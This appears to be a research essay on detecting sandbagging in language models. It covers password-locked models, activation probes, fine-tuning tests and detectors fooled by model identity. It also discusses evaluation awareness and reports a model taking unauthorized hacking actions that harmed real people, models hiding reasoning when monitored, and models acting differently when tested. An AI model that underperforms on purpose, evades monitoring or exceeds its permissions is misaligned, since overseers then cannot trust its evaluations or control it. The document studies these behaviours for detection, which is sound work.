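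### Transcripts, prompts and probes

The blue team read transcripts by hand and with language models, looking for implausible mistakes. It found nothing suspicious in Cedar, but plenty in the benign models. One automated analysis flagged Baobab's 49.9% accuracy on a science test as a possible sign that the model was aiming for an inconspicuous 50%.

Yew shows how much such judgments depend on prior expectations. It was the same model as the blue team's trusted reference, but padded to look larger. The team expected a larger model to be more capable, so it was suspicious of ordinary failures, such as repeating commands that had already failed.

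The team also tried many prompts, expecting a sandbagging model's scores to jump when a prompt happened to unlock its ability. But benign models improved too, sometimes with irrelevant prompts such as Bible verses, and Cedar improved less than Yew. The team correctly suspected Oak of sandbagging on the hacking exercises after its score there rose by 8 points. The team never found a principled way to tell a suspicious gain from a harmless one.

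The best evidence in the first phase came from activation probes similar to the statement probe that Cooney and colleagues tested. Their scores were clearly higher on Cedar than on the reference model across many tests. In an analysis after the game, the scores were also higher on Cedar without the password than with it, even when only right answers or only wrong answers were compared. Tic-tac-toe was a puzzling exception, because the probes indicated more deception when Cedar played well.

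On Oak and Baobab, the probes gave high scores to double negatives. Oak's final-layer probe also failed a validation check because its score did not rise when the researchers told the model to underperform, so they rightly ignored it. Maple's scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary conversations, but the difference disappeared when Taylor and colleagues later used a larger, more varied set.

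Methods the researchers tried after the game, when they knew the answers, gave no clearer results. In one, they added random noise to the weights, which might disrupt whatever makes a model underperform. They then divided the best accuracy at any noise level by the accuracy without noise. This ratio averaged 1.09 on tasks where a model sandbagged and 1.04 where it did not, compared with about 2 for models that were only prompted to sandbag. With a sparse autoencoder, they found features for errors and refusals in Cedar and Oak, but the strongest feature in the original Llama during the tests was also about refusing requests.

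### Training as a behavioral test

In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned every suspect except Yew, which it did not have time to train. Each run used a single transcript of Claude solving a problem from one of the tests. One example can teach a model little that is new, so a large improvement suggests that the model already had the ability. This behavioral test of ability does not depend on the model's cooperation in the original test.

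Cedar's scores rose above the level it reached with the password, and rose most on the tests where it had been holding back most. The team ran out of time to train Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers trained it on them afterwards, its score rose by about 35 points, although the password raised it by only 13. Training can also make a model better at the task, so the size of an improvement does not measure how much ability the model was hiding.

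Benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, so the team remained suspicious of it, and the reference model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the example.

The team kept the highest-scoring version of each trained model, which can make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. If a model's true accuracy stays at 50%, the highest score from five independent 100-question tests will average about 56%. An auditor can avoid this error by using one set of questions to choose the version and another to measure the improvement.

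As an invented example, suppose that training produces a gain of at least 10 points in 95% of sandbagging cases and 30% of benign ones. Such a gain has a likelihood ratio of 3.2 and raises a 10% prior probability of sandbagging to 26%. If there is no such gain, the ratio is 0.07 and the probability falls from 10% to 0.8%. At these rates, training is much better at ruling out sandbagging than at confirming it.

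But a negative result is evidence only about the task in the training example. Training Cedar on a science problem also raised its hacking score by 17 points, while training Oak on reasoning or programming did not improve its hacking score. The team took this as a sign that Oak was benign. A model that underperforms because of its goals might also resist training better than one that a red team has locked with a password. If so, the 95% figure would be too high.

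Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training before tests of dangerous abilities, whether or not anyone suspects sandbagging. The score after training is a better estimate of what the model can do, but it is weak evidence of what the model knew beforehand. The training may also erase evidence of that knowledge, so an auditor interested in what the model believed should keep a copy from before this training.

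### Whether combining the evidence helped

The blue team combined its evidence by judgment, without a formula. In the first phase, this led to a worse estimate for Cedar than the probes alone would have given. The probe scores were high, but the transcripts looked innocent and the prompts had little effect, and the team trusted the transcripts and prompts over the probes.

A formula might have made the same mistake. In a practice game with simpler models, reading transcripts had exposed one of two sandbagging models without a false alarm on the three benign ones. The exposed model had learned from instructions to underperform, and it sometimes made obviously intentional errors. Suppose that the practice game suggests a likelihood ratio of 0.3 for clean transcripts, and that a high probe score has a ratio of 4. With a prior of 40%, the combined estimate for Cedar is 44%. But Cedar's mistakes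 imitated those of a weak model, so its clean transcripts were hardly any evidence. With a ratio of 1 for them, the estimate is 73%. (The ratios are again invented.)

Adding the probes could have made a wrong estimate about Baobab more confident. Its odd habits, including double negatives, made its transcripts look suspicious and also set off the probes. A formula that treated these two false alarms as independent evidence would have counted the same habits twice.

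Training resolved the conflict over Cedar and lowered the estimate for Maple, which was benign. It also led the team to abandon a correct suspicion of Oak because the one test that mattered was missing. Taylor and colleagues could not estimate error rates for any method because they had only ten models across both games and a single blue team. The study therefore does not show how to weight the methods to combine them better.

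### Underperformance without a belief

The password proves that Cedar and Oak could do better, but not that they knew they could. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *auditing games for sandbagging paper*, an informal commentary on the game, two of the researchers write that their models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The models may have learned to underperform by reflex when they were trained to imitate a weaker model. The commentary adds that a password-locked model is structurally no different from a benign one that does badly with the wrong prompt, since both would perform better with a different prompt.

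The game therefore mostly tests whether the blue team can find hidden ability. The team's attempts to get the models to incriminate themselves failed, but the same attempts might work on a model that knows it is holding back. The probes' success with Cedar shows that its activations change when it underperforms. The researchers take this as weak evidence that Cedar was "dimly aware" of what it was doing, but the probes might also respond to some other difference between imitating a weak model and answering normally.

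Asking a model whether it sandbags is not a reliable test. Cooney and colleagues put eleven yes-or-no questions about training and sandbagging to these models and to several that nobody had trained to sandbag. Oak correctly answered that it sandbags on hacking exercises when it has tools, but the original Llama 3.3 70B gave the same answer, so Oak's answer is almost no evidence that it sandbags. The original Llama also said that its training had taught it to imitate a weaker model, while Cedar, which had been trained to do so, said it had not. Gemma 3 27B and two gpt-oss models made no false confessions, so a similar confession from a model built on one of them would be stronger evidence.

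The introspection adapter that Shenoy and colleagues trained made Cedar and Oak report underperformance more often than comparable models did, but the reports did not identify either model's specific behavior. This is consistent with the models having no clear idea of what they were doing, but the adapter may instead have been too weak to elicit what they knew.

The red team also worked on another model, Willow, but did not finish it in time. Willow learned from explicit instructions to underperform, and further training removed the obvious signs, so it is more likely to think of itself as sandbagging. When Cooney and colleagues questioned it, Willow said that it underperformed strategically, but also that it had been trained to attack humanity. An auditor would need better evidence than these answers before using Willow to test detectors of belief.

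### Detectors that recognize the model

The blue team was not allowed to compare suspects with each other, partly to stop it from exploiting accidental differences between them. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues show how misleading such differences can be. They trained probes to separate deceptive from honest text using text embeddings, which are vectors that summarize a text's content and style. Despite the name "probe", this method is black-box because it needs only the text.

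The detector caught 89% of sandbagging cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and sandbagging text came from the same model. It had learned to recognize which model wrote the text. It could also separate two models' texts when both were honest, which a deception detector should not be able to do.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that every sandbagging answer in a test comes from model A and every honest one from model B. A detector that flags all of A's answers and none of B's gets a perfect score. On A alone, it flags honest and sandbagging answers equally often, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 1. If researchers raise the threshold until the detector flags only 2% of A's honest answers, it will also flag only about 2% of A's sandbagging ones.

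Lin and colleagues found a similar problem with a trusted model that reads answers and rates how suspicious they are. Its suspicion ratings had a correlation of −0.66 with correctness, so it largely treated wrong answers as suspicious. This is a serious flaw when trying to determine whether a wrong answer was deliberate.

Combining signals can make such a flaw harder to see. If an embedding detector, a probe and a monitor can all identify model A, their outputs will agree, and a combiner trained on the mixed data will learn to weight them heavily. Its high score on similar mixed data would then seem to confirm that combining signals works.

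Researchers should test the fused score and each of its inputs on the same model with and without sandbagging, comparing answers that are equally correct. They should also check that the score is near chance at distinguishing honest answers from two different models. The probes on Cedar did well within one model, where their scores fell with the password and the difference remained after controlling for correctness, but they did badly between honest models because Baobab's double negatives alone triggered them.

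Lin and colleagues also tried a method based on whether a model behaves consistently across contexts. It caught 67% of cases of deliberate underperformance with a false-alarm rate of 5%, for a likelihood ratio of about 13. If the prior probability of deliberate underperformance were 5%, one flag would raise it to 41%. That is useful evidence, but the researchers still regard the problem as open.

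### Whether the model believes it is being tested

A model that sandbags strategically has to judge when it is being tested. Researchers call this judgment evaluation awareness, and they can look for it, as they would any other belief, in the model's reasoning text, behavior and activations.

AISI looks for signs of this belief when it tests models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), says that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the same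 figure.

A model can consider a possibility without believing it. The 96% also doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real use, because that depends on how often it has the same thought in ordinary work. If the rate there is 90%, the thought hardly distinguishes the two. If the rate is only 10%, the thought is nearly ten times as common in tests, and the model could behave differently in them.

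Reasoning text that never mentions a test is weak evidence that the model does not suspect one. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning when the company told them they were being monitored. AISI also found that, without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra could solve math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. A model that can do this may also be able to conclude, without writing it down, that it is being tested.

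A behavioral test compares the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. If these signs affect behavior only by changing the belief, the difference in the rate of bad behavior is

rate without signs − rate with signs = (b_with − b_without) × (r_real − r_test)

Here b is how often the model believes it is in a test, measured with and without the signs, and r is how often it misbehaves, measured when it believes the situation is real and when it believes it is a test. Suppose the model misbehaves 21% of the time when it thinks the situation is real and 1% when it suspects a test. If the signs raise the share of runs in which it suspects a test from 20% to 90%, its misbehavior rate falls by 14 points. If they raise that share from 90% to 96%, the rate falls by only 1.2 points, and researchers would need about 2,500 runs with the signs and 2,500 without them to detect the change reliably.

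A model that nearly always suspects it is being tested may seem unaffected by that suspicion because researchers never managed to remove it. They could try implanting the belief that no test is under way, but they would need to check that the implant had worked before interpreting the results.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of an AISI hacking exercise with internet access. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in later tests, but that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested. The disagreement is hard to settle because good behavior in a recognizable test fits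 both explanations.

A model's reasoning about a test can also conflict with its answers to direct questions. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replicated the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. Yet it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The question may have changed its belief by drawing attention to the issue, or the reasoning may have been an excuse for something it would have done anyway. The researchers recommend counting such actions as evidence of misalignment even when the reasoning mentions a simulation.

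Activations can provide evidence that a model is aware of a test even when it never says so, as the text descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations did. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review audit transcripts and a judge score them from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a specific choice. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

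This 43% is compatible with AISI's 96% because the tests were different, and a model can consider that it is being tested without letting this affect its choices. To learn what the readouts add to the model's statements, researchers would have to score both on the same transcripts and count the cases in which only one indicates awareness. cheema also criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction.

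Labels are a problem here too, because researchers know which conversations are tests but not which ones the model believes are tests. A probe trained to separate tests from real conversations might learn to recognize artificial prompts, much as Lin and colleagues' detector learned to recognize models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

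When a model scores low on a test, its awareness of being tested is only weak evidence of sandbagging, since a cooperative model may notice the test just as often. A readout that links this awareness to a deliberately wrong answer would be much stronger evidence, provided that it rarely appears when the same model makes an honest mistake.
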